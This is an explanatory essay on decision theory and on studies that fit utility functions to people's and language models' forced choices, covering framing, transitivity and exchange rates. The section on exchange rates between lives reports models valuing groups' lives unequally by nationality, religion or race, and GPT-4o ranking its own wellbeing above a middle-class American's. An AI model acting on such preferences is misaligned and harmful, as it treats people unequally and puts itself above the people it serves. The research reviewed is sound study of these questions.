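with a slightly different equation when all the outcomes are gains or all are losses. This differs from expected utility in two ways. First, v measures gains and losses from a reference point, often the person's current position, and not her total wealth. The function flattens out in both directions, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 matters more than the difference between gaining $110 and $120. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. Second, the decision weight w(p) replaces the probability p. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones, though w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1.

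Some made-up but plausible values show how the weights explain the choices between $30 and $45. Let w(0.8) = 0.6, w(0.25) = 0.29 and w(0.2) = 0.26, and suppose that gaining $30 is worth 70% as much to someone as gaining $45. If v(45) = 1, the sure $30 has a value of 0.7 and the 80% chance of $45 has a value of 0.6, so she takes the sure $30. In the other choice, the 25% chance of $30 has a value of 0.29 × 0.7 = 0.203 and the 20% chance of $45 has a value of 0.26, so she switches to the $45 gamble. With these weights, anyone who values $30 at between 60% and 90% of $45 would switch. In expected utility theory, both thresholds are 80%, so nobody should switch.

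The shape of v explains the choices in the disease problem. When the options are described as lives saved, the reference point is that everyone dies. Saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so saving 200 for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. When the options are described as deaths, the reference point is that everyone lives. Each additional death then adds less badness than the one before, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600.

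To predict the shift, however, we need to know which reference point the wording will induce, and the formula doesn't specify that. It covers the two disease questions because we can guess how people will read them, but it would be less useful for a wording that suggested no obvious reference point. Tversky and Kahneman called the theory approximate and incomplete, and noted that an S-shaped value function and a consistent set of decision weights don't describe some individuals well. Even with the right reference point, the theory can't account for some findings, because it still gives each gamble a single value.

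### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If someone assigns each bet a single value, she should choose the bet for which she would demand the higher price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had nearly equal average payoffs. One pair was:

- the safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
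- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have average payoffs of $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

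Random error can't easily explain such a lopsided result. Indifference can't either, because the students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the ratings were just as high in the pairs where they later reversed. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. When choosing between two bets, they have no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, varying the amount to win affected only people's bids, and varying the amount to lose affected only their choices.

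In that experiment, people gave buying prices instead of selling prices, and reversals became less common. Selling prices for the long shots had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected payoff, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. Even so, 46 of the 66 people whose answers the researchers analysed made the predicted reversal at a higher rate than the opposite one.

In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random counteroffer after a student named her selling price for a bet. If the counteroffer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise she played it. She couldn't gain by exaggerating, because her price decided whether she sold, not how much she received. The experimenter explained this at length, repeated every question three times and reminded the students of their earlier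 answers before the final round. The students still chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 32% of cases, while they chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet in 5%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979, changing the method in several ways that might have made the effect disappear. The effect persisted (Collins and James, 2015), though Cox and Grether made reversals less common in a 1996 study.

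A utility function fitted to the choices would rank many of the safe bets above the long shots, and one fitted to the selling prices would reverse those rankings. Each function might predict further answers of the same kind very well, but collecting more choices or prices wouldn't show which bet a student really preferred. Lichtenstein and Slovic objected only to expected utility as a description of this behaviour, and didn't insist on calling the behaviour irrational.

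### Do preferences run in cycles?

A transitive ranking of the options is the minimum that any utility function needs. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to find people who lacked one. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
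| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each gamble's chance of winning as a black sector on a disc, so the chances looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the bigger prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chances between a and e was easy to see, so the same people might choose e over a for its better chance of winning.

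Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. Tversky brought them back for five weekly sessions, in which they made each of the ten comparisons 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but he chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another described using exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether it could make his preferences intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

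Since people don't always answer the same question the same way, Tversky counted someone as preferring x to y if that person chose x more than half the time. By this standard, he found statistically significant cycles in five of the eight participants. He had selected both the gambles and the participants to produce cycles, and was not trying to estimate how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to Tversky's definition of intransitive preferences. In their example, a student named Jim meets his adviser three times a week and each time lets her choose between two of three places: the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's definition, her preferences form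 a cycle. But she always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking is transitive on any given day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices across days.

They therefore propose a different hypothesis, on which a person has some transitive ranking at every moment but the ranking can vary. This is a kind of random utility model. It may seem too permissive to test, but it limits how often each choice can occur. Suppose someone prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time. Each preference is missing at most 10% of the time, so she must have both at least 80% of the time, and whenever she has both, transitivity requires her to prefer x to z. In general, if P(x, y) is the probability that she chooses x over y, then

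P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For Jim's adviser the sum is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, the maximum allowed. But overall this test is stricter than Tversky's, because fewer combinations of choice probabilities pass it. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, would pass his test and fail this one, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Tversky's first participant also fails this one. He chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, so his sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each comparison was repeated only 20 times, so some excess over 1 could be due to chance.

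Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets from earlier studies, each of which pooled answers from a group of people. Only four violated the inequalities by a statistically significant margin, about as many as we would expect by chance with a 5% threshold. This is weaker evidence for transitivity than it looks, because pooled answers can satisfy the inequalities even if some members of the group have cyclical preferences that other members' answers hide. Regenwetter and colleagues also gave these results little weight, since some of the studies may not have obtained independent answers. They turned to experiments that tested each person repeatedly.

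Researchers still disagree about how to interpret those experiments. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistics and concluded that only one of his eight participants had a significant majority cycle. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used more accurate methods and found three. They also report that the changing-rankings model fits at least six of the eight well, but a Bayesian analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against the model for three. In four later experiments that used Tversky's gambles, adjusted for currency and inflation, the choices of about a quarter of participants were strong evidence against the model.

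Ranyard and colleagues favour a model in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in probabilities, without first giving each gamble a value. This model can produce cycles, and it fits six of Tversky's eight participants. But in Iverson and Falmagne's analysis, a transitive model also fits five of those six, so their choices are consistent with either model. For about a fifth of the participants in all five experiments, Ranyard and colleagues' model did better than its main rival, in which people ignore any difference below a threshold.

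Some people probably have cyclical preferences among these gambles, but the gambles make cycles unusually likely. In a separate test with 36 students, 13 showed Tversky's pattern with the original set, and only six did when he doubled the steps in probability. The average payoffs of the original gambles also differ by at most 37 cents. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) summarize the research on people in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They note that intransitive judgments occur mostly among options of nearly equal utility, and that gross violations are rare once a model allows for noise in the answers. A ranking that gets these close comparisons wrong can still predict the others well.

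None of these tests shows that people's preferences are complete, because participants had to pick one gamble each time. Regenwetter and colleagues think it unrealistic to rule out indifference or a lack of preference between gambles with complicated trade-offs.

### Spending a budget

People do better in experiments that resemble shopping. The participant divides a fixed budget between two goods, then repeats the task at different prices. By Afriat's theorem, a utility function that increases with the amount of each good can account for all the purchases if and only if they satisfy an axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if a chain of choices reveals basket x to be at least as good as basket y, then x must have cost at least the full budget when the participant bought y.

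Few people satisfy the axiom perfectly over many choices, so economists measure how far they fall short. The usual measure is Afriat's efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a shopper has $30 to spend on two days:

| Day | Price of apples | Price of loaves | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 6 apples, 12 loaves | $27 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 11 apples, 8 loaves | $24 |

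On day 1 she could have bought the second basket and kept $3, revealing that she prefers the first. On day 2 she could have bought the first basket and kept $6, revealing that she prefers the second. No utility function that values extra food can fit both purchases. But if we count a rejected basket as worse only when it cost less than $27, which is 90% of her budget, the contradiction disappears, because the second basket cost exactly $27 on day 1 and that comparison drops out. With any higher threshold the contradiction would remain, so her index is 0.9. Roughly speaking, a single utility function fits her purchases if we allow for her wasting a tenth of her budget.

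The largest well-known study of this kind is *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014). In it, 1,182 Dutch adults each divided 25 budgets between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random with equal chances, would pay out. The average consistency index was 0.88. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This suggests that the index reflects more than skill at laboratory tasks, though it doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthier.

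An average of 0.88 means many people's choices came fairly close to fitting some utility function. It doesn't mean they maximised expected utility, because the axiom permits any stable ranking of the pairs of amounts in the two accounts. For example, someone who always put everything in the first account, even when the second offered more money per euro at the same odds, would score a perfect 1. The index can also equal 1 when the data violate the axiom, as Andrews points out, if a rejected basket cost exactly the whole budget. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the shopper's inconsistencies. These are positive exactly when she violates the axiom, but a tiny change in her purchases can make them jump.

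The task also avoids everything that caused problems in the earlier experiments. The wording and response format stay the same, and the participant never has to price an account she has already chosen.

### Predicting thousands of gambles

Researchers choose the few questions in experiments like Allais's because people's answers contradict a particular theory, so the results can't show how often that theory fails on questions not chosen this way. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and compared how well different theories predicted choices on pairs that weren't used to fit them.

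Older comparisons usually assumed a particular formula for each theory's curves, so a theory could do badly because the formula was wrong. Peterson and colleagues instead used neural networks to learn the best utility function for expected utility theory, and the best value and weighting functions for prospect theory. Prospect theory better predicted choices between gambles that weren't used in training, so its advantage can't be due merely to the flexibility that Liang measured.

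Models that allowed for context did better still. In these models, how much a prize or probability counts can depend on the others on offer, including those in the competing gamble. Expected utility theory and prospect theory don't allow this, because they evaluate each gamble separately and then compare the results. Peterson and colleagues found that a fairly simple model captured much of the improvement. It combines two utility functions and two weighting functions in a mixture that varies with the pair of gambles.

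These results concern small gambles for money, and expected utility theory can still be useful even there. In the transfer tests by Andrews and colleagues, the simpler economic models generalized better to unfamiliar lotteries than flexible algorithms did. The contextual model is better for a forecaster who has data on thousands of choices about the same kind of gamble, but a simple utility function may work better for one who has data on only a few dozen choices and must predict a new kind of gamble.

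How well a utility function describes people's choices depends less on whether they involve groceries or gambles than on how much the question changes. When the format stays the same and the options aren't close to a tie, a single function approximately reproduces most people's choices and predicts new ones better than guessing. It does much worse when the wording or the type of answer changes. In the disease problem, 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, but only 22% of the second group did when the same outcomes were worded differently.

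## Forced-choice surveys of language models

Tversky took five weeks to ask each participant the same ten comparisons 20 times. A researcher can ask a language model as many questions as the budget allows, each in a new conversation. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected about 180,000 answers this way from each of 23 models and concluded that the more capable models have coherent preferences, which a utility function describes well. Several later studies reuse the method, and others dispute what the method measures.

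### From one-letter answers to utilities

The survey's outcomes are 500 short texts. Some are about the model ("You receive a kayak"), and others are about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presents two of these texts as options A and B, describes them as observations about the state of the world, and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model must answer with a single letter. Because models sometimes favour one of the letters, the researchers asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order. If a model chose x over y in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for x.

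The researchers used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, about 7%, to fit each model's utilities. They began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared twice. After fitting utilities to the answers, they added as many as 500 new pairs and refitted, repeating this until they had used all 8,965. They favoured pairs whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far and had similar fitted utilities, because a choice between outcomes with very different utilities, such as an asteroid impact and a kayak, reveals very little. They then tested the utilities on other pairs, chosen at random.

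To turn the answers into utilities, they used a random utility model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In a Thurstonian model, the utility of outcome x varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are one apart and both variances are 1, the agent chooses x with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. If both variances are 4, the probability falls to Φ(1/√8) ≈ 0.64, because larger fluctuations reverse the order more often. Fitting the model means finding the 500 means and 500 variances that bring these probabilities as close as possible to the observed frequencies.

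This model rules out much more than Regenwetter and colleagues' model of changing rankings does. Whatever the variances, the agent chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when μ_x is larger than μ_y, so its majority preferences can't form a cycle like the one in the preferences of Jim's adviser. A language model's answers could easily fail to fit, so a good fit is informative.

### How well one ranking fits

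Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, with a simulated chooser that answers at random:

| Measure | Random chooser | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Share of triples that form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% |
| Held-out accuracy | 50.3% | 92.0% |

The random chooser scores more than 50% on the first measure because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The cycle rates were converted from logarithms of −0.484 and −1.61. Mazeika and colleagues report that cycles fall below 1% in the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o is higher. All these scores are from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested.

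Across the models, held-out accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers use as a rough measure of general capability. More capable models also answered more decisively and had fewer cycles in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherence emerges with scale.

An accuracy of 92% meets only the second of the three standards of fit. The held-out pairs use the same 500 texts, question and one-letter answers as the pairs used for fitting. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o's answers to one kind of question are consistent with each other, but not that the utilities predict its choices among new outcomes or its answers in another format. Mazeika and colleagues also refit the utilities after changing the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels. They found high correlations between the versions for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini,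 but every version still asked for a choice between two options.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into six equal groups, from terrible to excellent, always preferred an outcome from a better group, and chose at random between outcomes in the same group. Someone who knew only the groups could predict about 92% of its answers, because five-sixths of all pairs span two groups and they would guess half of the rest correctly. GPT-4o's ranking may well be finer than this, but the accuracy figure alone can't show that it is.

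Other researchers have since applied the method to different outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education, so its results don't depend on how pairs were selected. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a list of 500 concepts and fixes every variance at 1, as in the 76% example. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) mainly examines whether fitted utilities affect what models do, but it also checks whether saving more members of a group gets a higher utility than saving fewer. This check is useful because utilities can predict most answers and still get some obvious comparisons wrong.

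### Lotteries, activations and delays

Held-out accuracy concerns only the order of the outcomes. To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted utilities to them as they had to the other options. They then compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The average gap was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87. The trend was similar but weaker for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028.

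The method didn't guarantee the lottery result, because Thurstonian utilities get their scale from how often a model changes its answer, not from choices among gambles. However, a small average gap doesn't show that a model satisfies the independence axiom. Allais exposed a violation with two carefully chosen pairs of gambles, and a similar violation might barely affect an average over ordinary lotteries.

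The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models using linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The probes predicted the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations produced by that outcome's text alone. The resulting utilities predicted the preferences of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, little better than chance, but they predicted those of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B almost as well as utilities fitted directly to its answers.

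A large model's activations carry information about how it will rank an outcome, even when it has no alternative to compare it with. A representation theorem could not show this about the model's internals. But a probe can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use when it chooses. For example, the probe might detect how pleasant the text sounds, which would correlate with the model's preferences whether or not it caused them.

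In another experiment, models chose between $1,000 now and various amounts after delays of one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fit hyperbolic discounting, in which a payment delayed by n months keeps a fraction 1/(1 + kn) of its value, for some constant k. They didn't fit well with exponential discounting, in which each month of delay reduces a payment's value by the same percentage. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

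People also tend to discount hyperbolically, which can make them abandon their own plans. With k = 0.1 per month, $1,200 in three months is worth $923 today, so someone who discounts this way prefers to take $1,000 now. If we delay both payments by a year, the $1,200 is worth $480 today and the $1,000 is worth $455, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the year is over, they will take the $1,000 if they still measure delays from the current date. A utility function over dated payments fits the choices they make on any one day, but we need a different function once the date changes.

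### Exchange rates between lives

The most disputed results concern how models trade off the lives of different groups. The researchers asked models to compare outcomes in which various numbers of people from various groups benefit. For each group, they fitted a curve to the utilities,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people. They then calculated how many people from one group have the same utility as a given number from another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks GPT-4o directly, it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

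Such ratios are very sensitive to the curve's slope, a. Suppose a is 0.5 for two groups, but b is higher by 1 for one of them. It then takes e² ≈ 7 people from the less favoured group to match one person from the other. If a is 0.25, it takes e⁴ ≈ 55. In both cases, with variances of 1, a model choosing between one life from each group would choose the favoured group 76% of the time. A model whose answers depend little on the number of people will therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates, even if its preference between the groups is modest.

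The blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to later models in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one-eighth as much as saving a black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. OpenAI's GPT-5 valued the other racial groups almost equally, but white people only one-twentieth as much. Of the models compared, only xAI's Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing people equally across race and sex.

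In the same comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms refer to much the same people. This suggests that these numbers depend more on the wording than on the people described. When a survey's outcomes are short texts, a utility function may reflect the connotations of a text as well as the state of the world it describes.

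Critics also argue that models may read the questions as comparisons between pieces of news. If you learn that doctors have saved 500 people in some country from a terminal illness, you also learn that at least 500 people there were ill. You might be less pleased by this than by similar news from elsewhere, without thinking that the lives matter less. You could also welcome an unexpected $30 more than a report of one recovery, since people recover every day, but still save the person if you had to choose between the two.

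Mazeika has replied that he and his colleagues meant the options as news, which a model should judge against what it already believes about the world. He adds that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so the news should reveal little else about a country, and that specifying that the people "would otherwise die" gave similar results. The paper acknowledges that models may start from different assumptions. For example, a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure.

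The reply makes the questions clearer, but it weakens the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten lives for one, because that claim sounds like a prediction about a decision and the survey included no decisions. When critics reran the experiment and added to each option that the other group would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

Mazeika has also reported that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when a model can reason before it answers. He compares the quick and reasoned answers to people's intuitions and considered judgements. He accepts that such a model has no single utility function, because the value it assigns to an outcome depends on how much it reasons first. He still thinks the quick answers are worth studying, much as we would worry about a person who expressed hatred for some nationality even if he never acted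 on it. But the reasoned answers matter more for forecasting what a model will do when it reasons before making a serious decision.

### Indifference or no preference?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) shows that when GPT-4o compared lives from different countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, its answers implied a hierarchy of countries. When the scale had a fifth, neutral point, GPT-4o consistently rated the lives as equal.

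Mazeika and colleagues answer that forced choices do reveal indifference if each pair of options is presented in both orders. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it chose option A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount fell to $1,000. They infer that the model expresses indifference by always picking "A". Averaging over the two orders records this as a 50% preference, and it substantially improved the accuracy of the fitted utilities across many models.

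This is good evidence that order effects don't make the rest of the ranking meaningless. But it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000 or has a preferential gap. If it has a gap, it might keep answering "A" at $3,100 or even $4,000. The amounts in the example are too far apart to distinguish these possibilities. The Thurstonian model can't distinguish them either, because it treats every even split as indifference. Its high accuracy therefore can't establish that a language model's preferences are complete.

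### Testing the axioms separately

Work from 2026 tests the axioms more directly. To produce its next fragment of text, a language model computes a score u_i for every possible fragment i and picks fragment i with probability proportional to exp(u_i/τ), where τ is the temperature setting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove that this procedure is a random utility model in which the scores are the utilities. For a single question, this only restates the probabilities, but scores from different questions may be inconsistent, so researchers can test whether they are consistent. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly instead of asking each question 20 times.

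Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between pairs of investment portfolios without reasoning first. The prompts gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation. They showed each pair in both orders and corrected for the effect of position. Whenever one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, every model favoured it. To test transitivity, they looked at triples of portfolios in which a model's first two choices implied the third. The third choice matched the implied one at least 95% of the time in 11 of the models and 86% of the time in the other, Claude 4.5 Haiku.

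A very simple utility function also described these choices well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is a portfolio's expected return, σ is its standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. For GPT-4o, β was about 0.007. A portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% then has a utility of 4.1, while one with 12% and 20% has a utility of 8.2. With the scale factor that Buchanan and Foster estimated, GPT-4o should choose the second about 82% of the time. In the seven models with public weights, β and the scale factor accounted for 89–98% of the variation in the log-odds of the choices. The fit was looser in most of the proprietary models.

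The models did worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was inferior to both of the others. The addition shouldn't affect the relative odds of choosing the first two, but it often did. The average score of Google's Gemma 4 on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. Peterson and colleagues found that people's choices between gambles also depend on context. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This instability is a problem for exchange rates, which are calculated from the distances between utilities.

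Their results also support Mazeika and colleagues' account of order effects. When both options were the same portfolio, GPT-4o picked the same letter almost every time, but the order had little effect when one option was clearly better.

Moral questions give less orderly results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers collected 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity level (six in all) and order of presentation (two). In 60% of the sets, the model's majority preferences formed a single ranking. Coin tosses would produce a ranking only 0.24% of the time, since 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible patterns are rankings. But the model followed a ranking at least 90% of the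 time for every pair of principles in only 13% of the sets, and only 22% of the sets passed a test of whether the choices fit a ranking that varies from one choice to the next.

Presenting the same violations in the opposite order changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the probabilities over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. For three of those four models, including GPT-5.2, the ranking based on the averages matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

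Averaging over the two orders in which options are presented can produce a consistent ranking that the model followed in neither order. Suppose that in one order a model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and x over z 30%, which is a cycle. In the other order the figures are 20%, 70% and 80%, so the ranking is y, x, z. The averages are 55%, 80% and 55%, which give the ranking x, y, z. Mazeika and colleagues also average over orders, but not over different outcomes. Their averaging removes a distraction if a model favors the first option only when it is indifferent, but it hides a real inconsistency if the order changes which consideration decides the model's answer.

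Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that noise around one ranking doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies. If the same kind of independent noise affects every option, an agent that usually chooses x over y and y over z should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all of the tasks, which involved moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, seven models violated this rule by more than sampling error could explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order fixed. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

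The rule is stricter than Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each outcome its own variance. For example, if three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 15, 0.5 and 0.5, the agent chooses the second over the third 84% of the time but the first over the third only 69% of the time. Choices can therefore break the rule and still fit their model, but a majority cycle like GPT-OSS-20B's conflicts with it unless sampling error produced the cycle.

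Chawla and colleagues suggest that each answer comes from one of several rankings. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking, which they see as a sign that language models have plural preferences. But some mixtures may reflect inconsistent guesses rather than competing values. In a factual task about the populations of US cities, they estimated that OLMo 3 7B used the equivalent of nearly five rankings, although there is only one correct ranking.

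The 2026 studies all find that models' choices are far more orderly than chance would produce, and that averaging the choices or modelling them with a noise term can make them look more orderly than they are. The studies differ on how much reasoning matters. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models complied more when they reasoned before answering. They conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, a much harsher assessment than Buchanan and Foster's. The tests differed, however, and portfolios with two clearly stated numbers may be unusually easy to rank.

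With reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-4B almost always chose the gamble or sure sum with the higher average payoff. It showed little sign of the loss aversion and distorted probabilities that prospect theory describes in people. A utility function that values every dollar equally fits this behaviour, probably because the model calculates the averages and picks the larger one. It can't use this calculation to compare a kayak with a fall in global poverty.

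Expected utility did not fully describe Qwen3-4B's choices even when the outcomes were money. The model preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, which maximises expected utility only if the unknown chance is likely to be worse. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to feel fear, it turned down nearly every gamble, including very favourable ones. It complied with the axioms only slightly less under such prompts, so a utility function could still describe most of its choices, but not the same function as before.

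## What happens when the wording, the content or the question format changes?

Suppose a travel app asks a language model to choose between two hotel rooms, and the model picks the cheaper room one day and the more expensive one the next. If the two prompts were identical, the difference is random noise. If they listed the rooms in a different order, and the model tends to pick whichever comes first, the difference is a systematic framing effect, because the order is not a reason to prefer either room. If the second prompt added that the user's employer was paying, the difference is justified sensitivity to context, because that fact is a good reason to choose differently.

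A random utility model already allows for noise, and asking the question more often averages the noise out. Repetition doesn't remove a framing effect, because the average answer differs between the prompts, so no utility function that ranks only rooms fits both. Such a function can't fit justified sensitivity to who pays either, but a function that ranks combinations of a room and a payer can. Broome's test allows us to treat the same room with a different payer as a different option, since it can be rational to care who pays.

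Researchers can isolate framing effects by varying one irrelevant feature at a time. Earlier studies had found that language models show a bias between "yes" and "no" on moral dilemmas that people don't show. But researchers can't tell from a single wording whether the bias comes from the verdict, the word "no" or its position, since "no" is usually the last option. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, flipped each irrelevant feature in balanced pairs and found that the bias came from the order and wording of the answers, not from a change in moral judgement.

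### Improving one of the options

Another test changes an option's content in a way that should move the choice in only one direction. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the survey by Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They call each set of seven a ladder. One ladder in the paper's accompanying slides is built from "A human is happy for ten minutes". Its lowest version is a faint flicker of contentment, and its highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

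Suppose that, in direct comparisons, a model picks ordinary happiness (A) over saving one alligator from death (B), and intense happiness (A⁺) over ordinary happiness. It should then pick intense happiness over saving the alligator. If it picks the alligator instead, its preferences form a cycle (A⁺ over A, A over B, B over A⁺), so no utility function can represent them.

The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives and asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative yields a curve of seven percentages, which show how often the model chose each version over that alternative. A curve passes if it never falls as the versions improve. Each model produced about 3,000 curves. Across 16 combinations of model and settings, an average of 59.5% passed, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. When models compared two versions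 from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They usually recognised an improvement, but it didn't reliably make them choose the option more often over a third one.

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
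| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised scores for every size of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score. Scores didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4-Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence emerges with scale.

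They also argue that incoherence occurs mostly on topics where the training text contains conflicting views. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. However, these figures come from only four ladders about life and species, one about religion and three about personal freedom.

### What counts as a reversal

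A curve can fail this test without revealing a cycle. If a model chooses one version over the alligator 90% of the time and a better version 85% of the time, the curve falls, but the model still prefers both versions to the alligator. A majority cycle requires the curve to drop from above 50% to below 50%.

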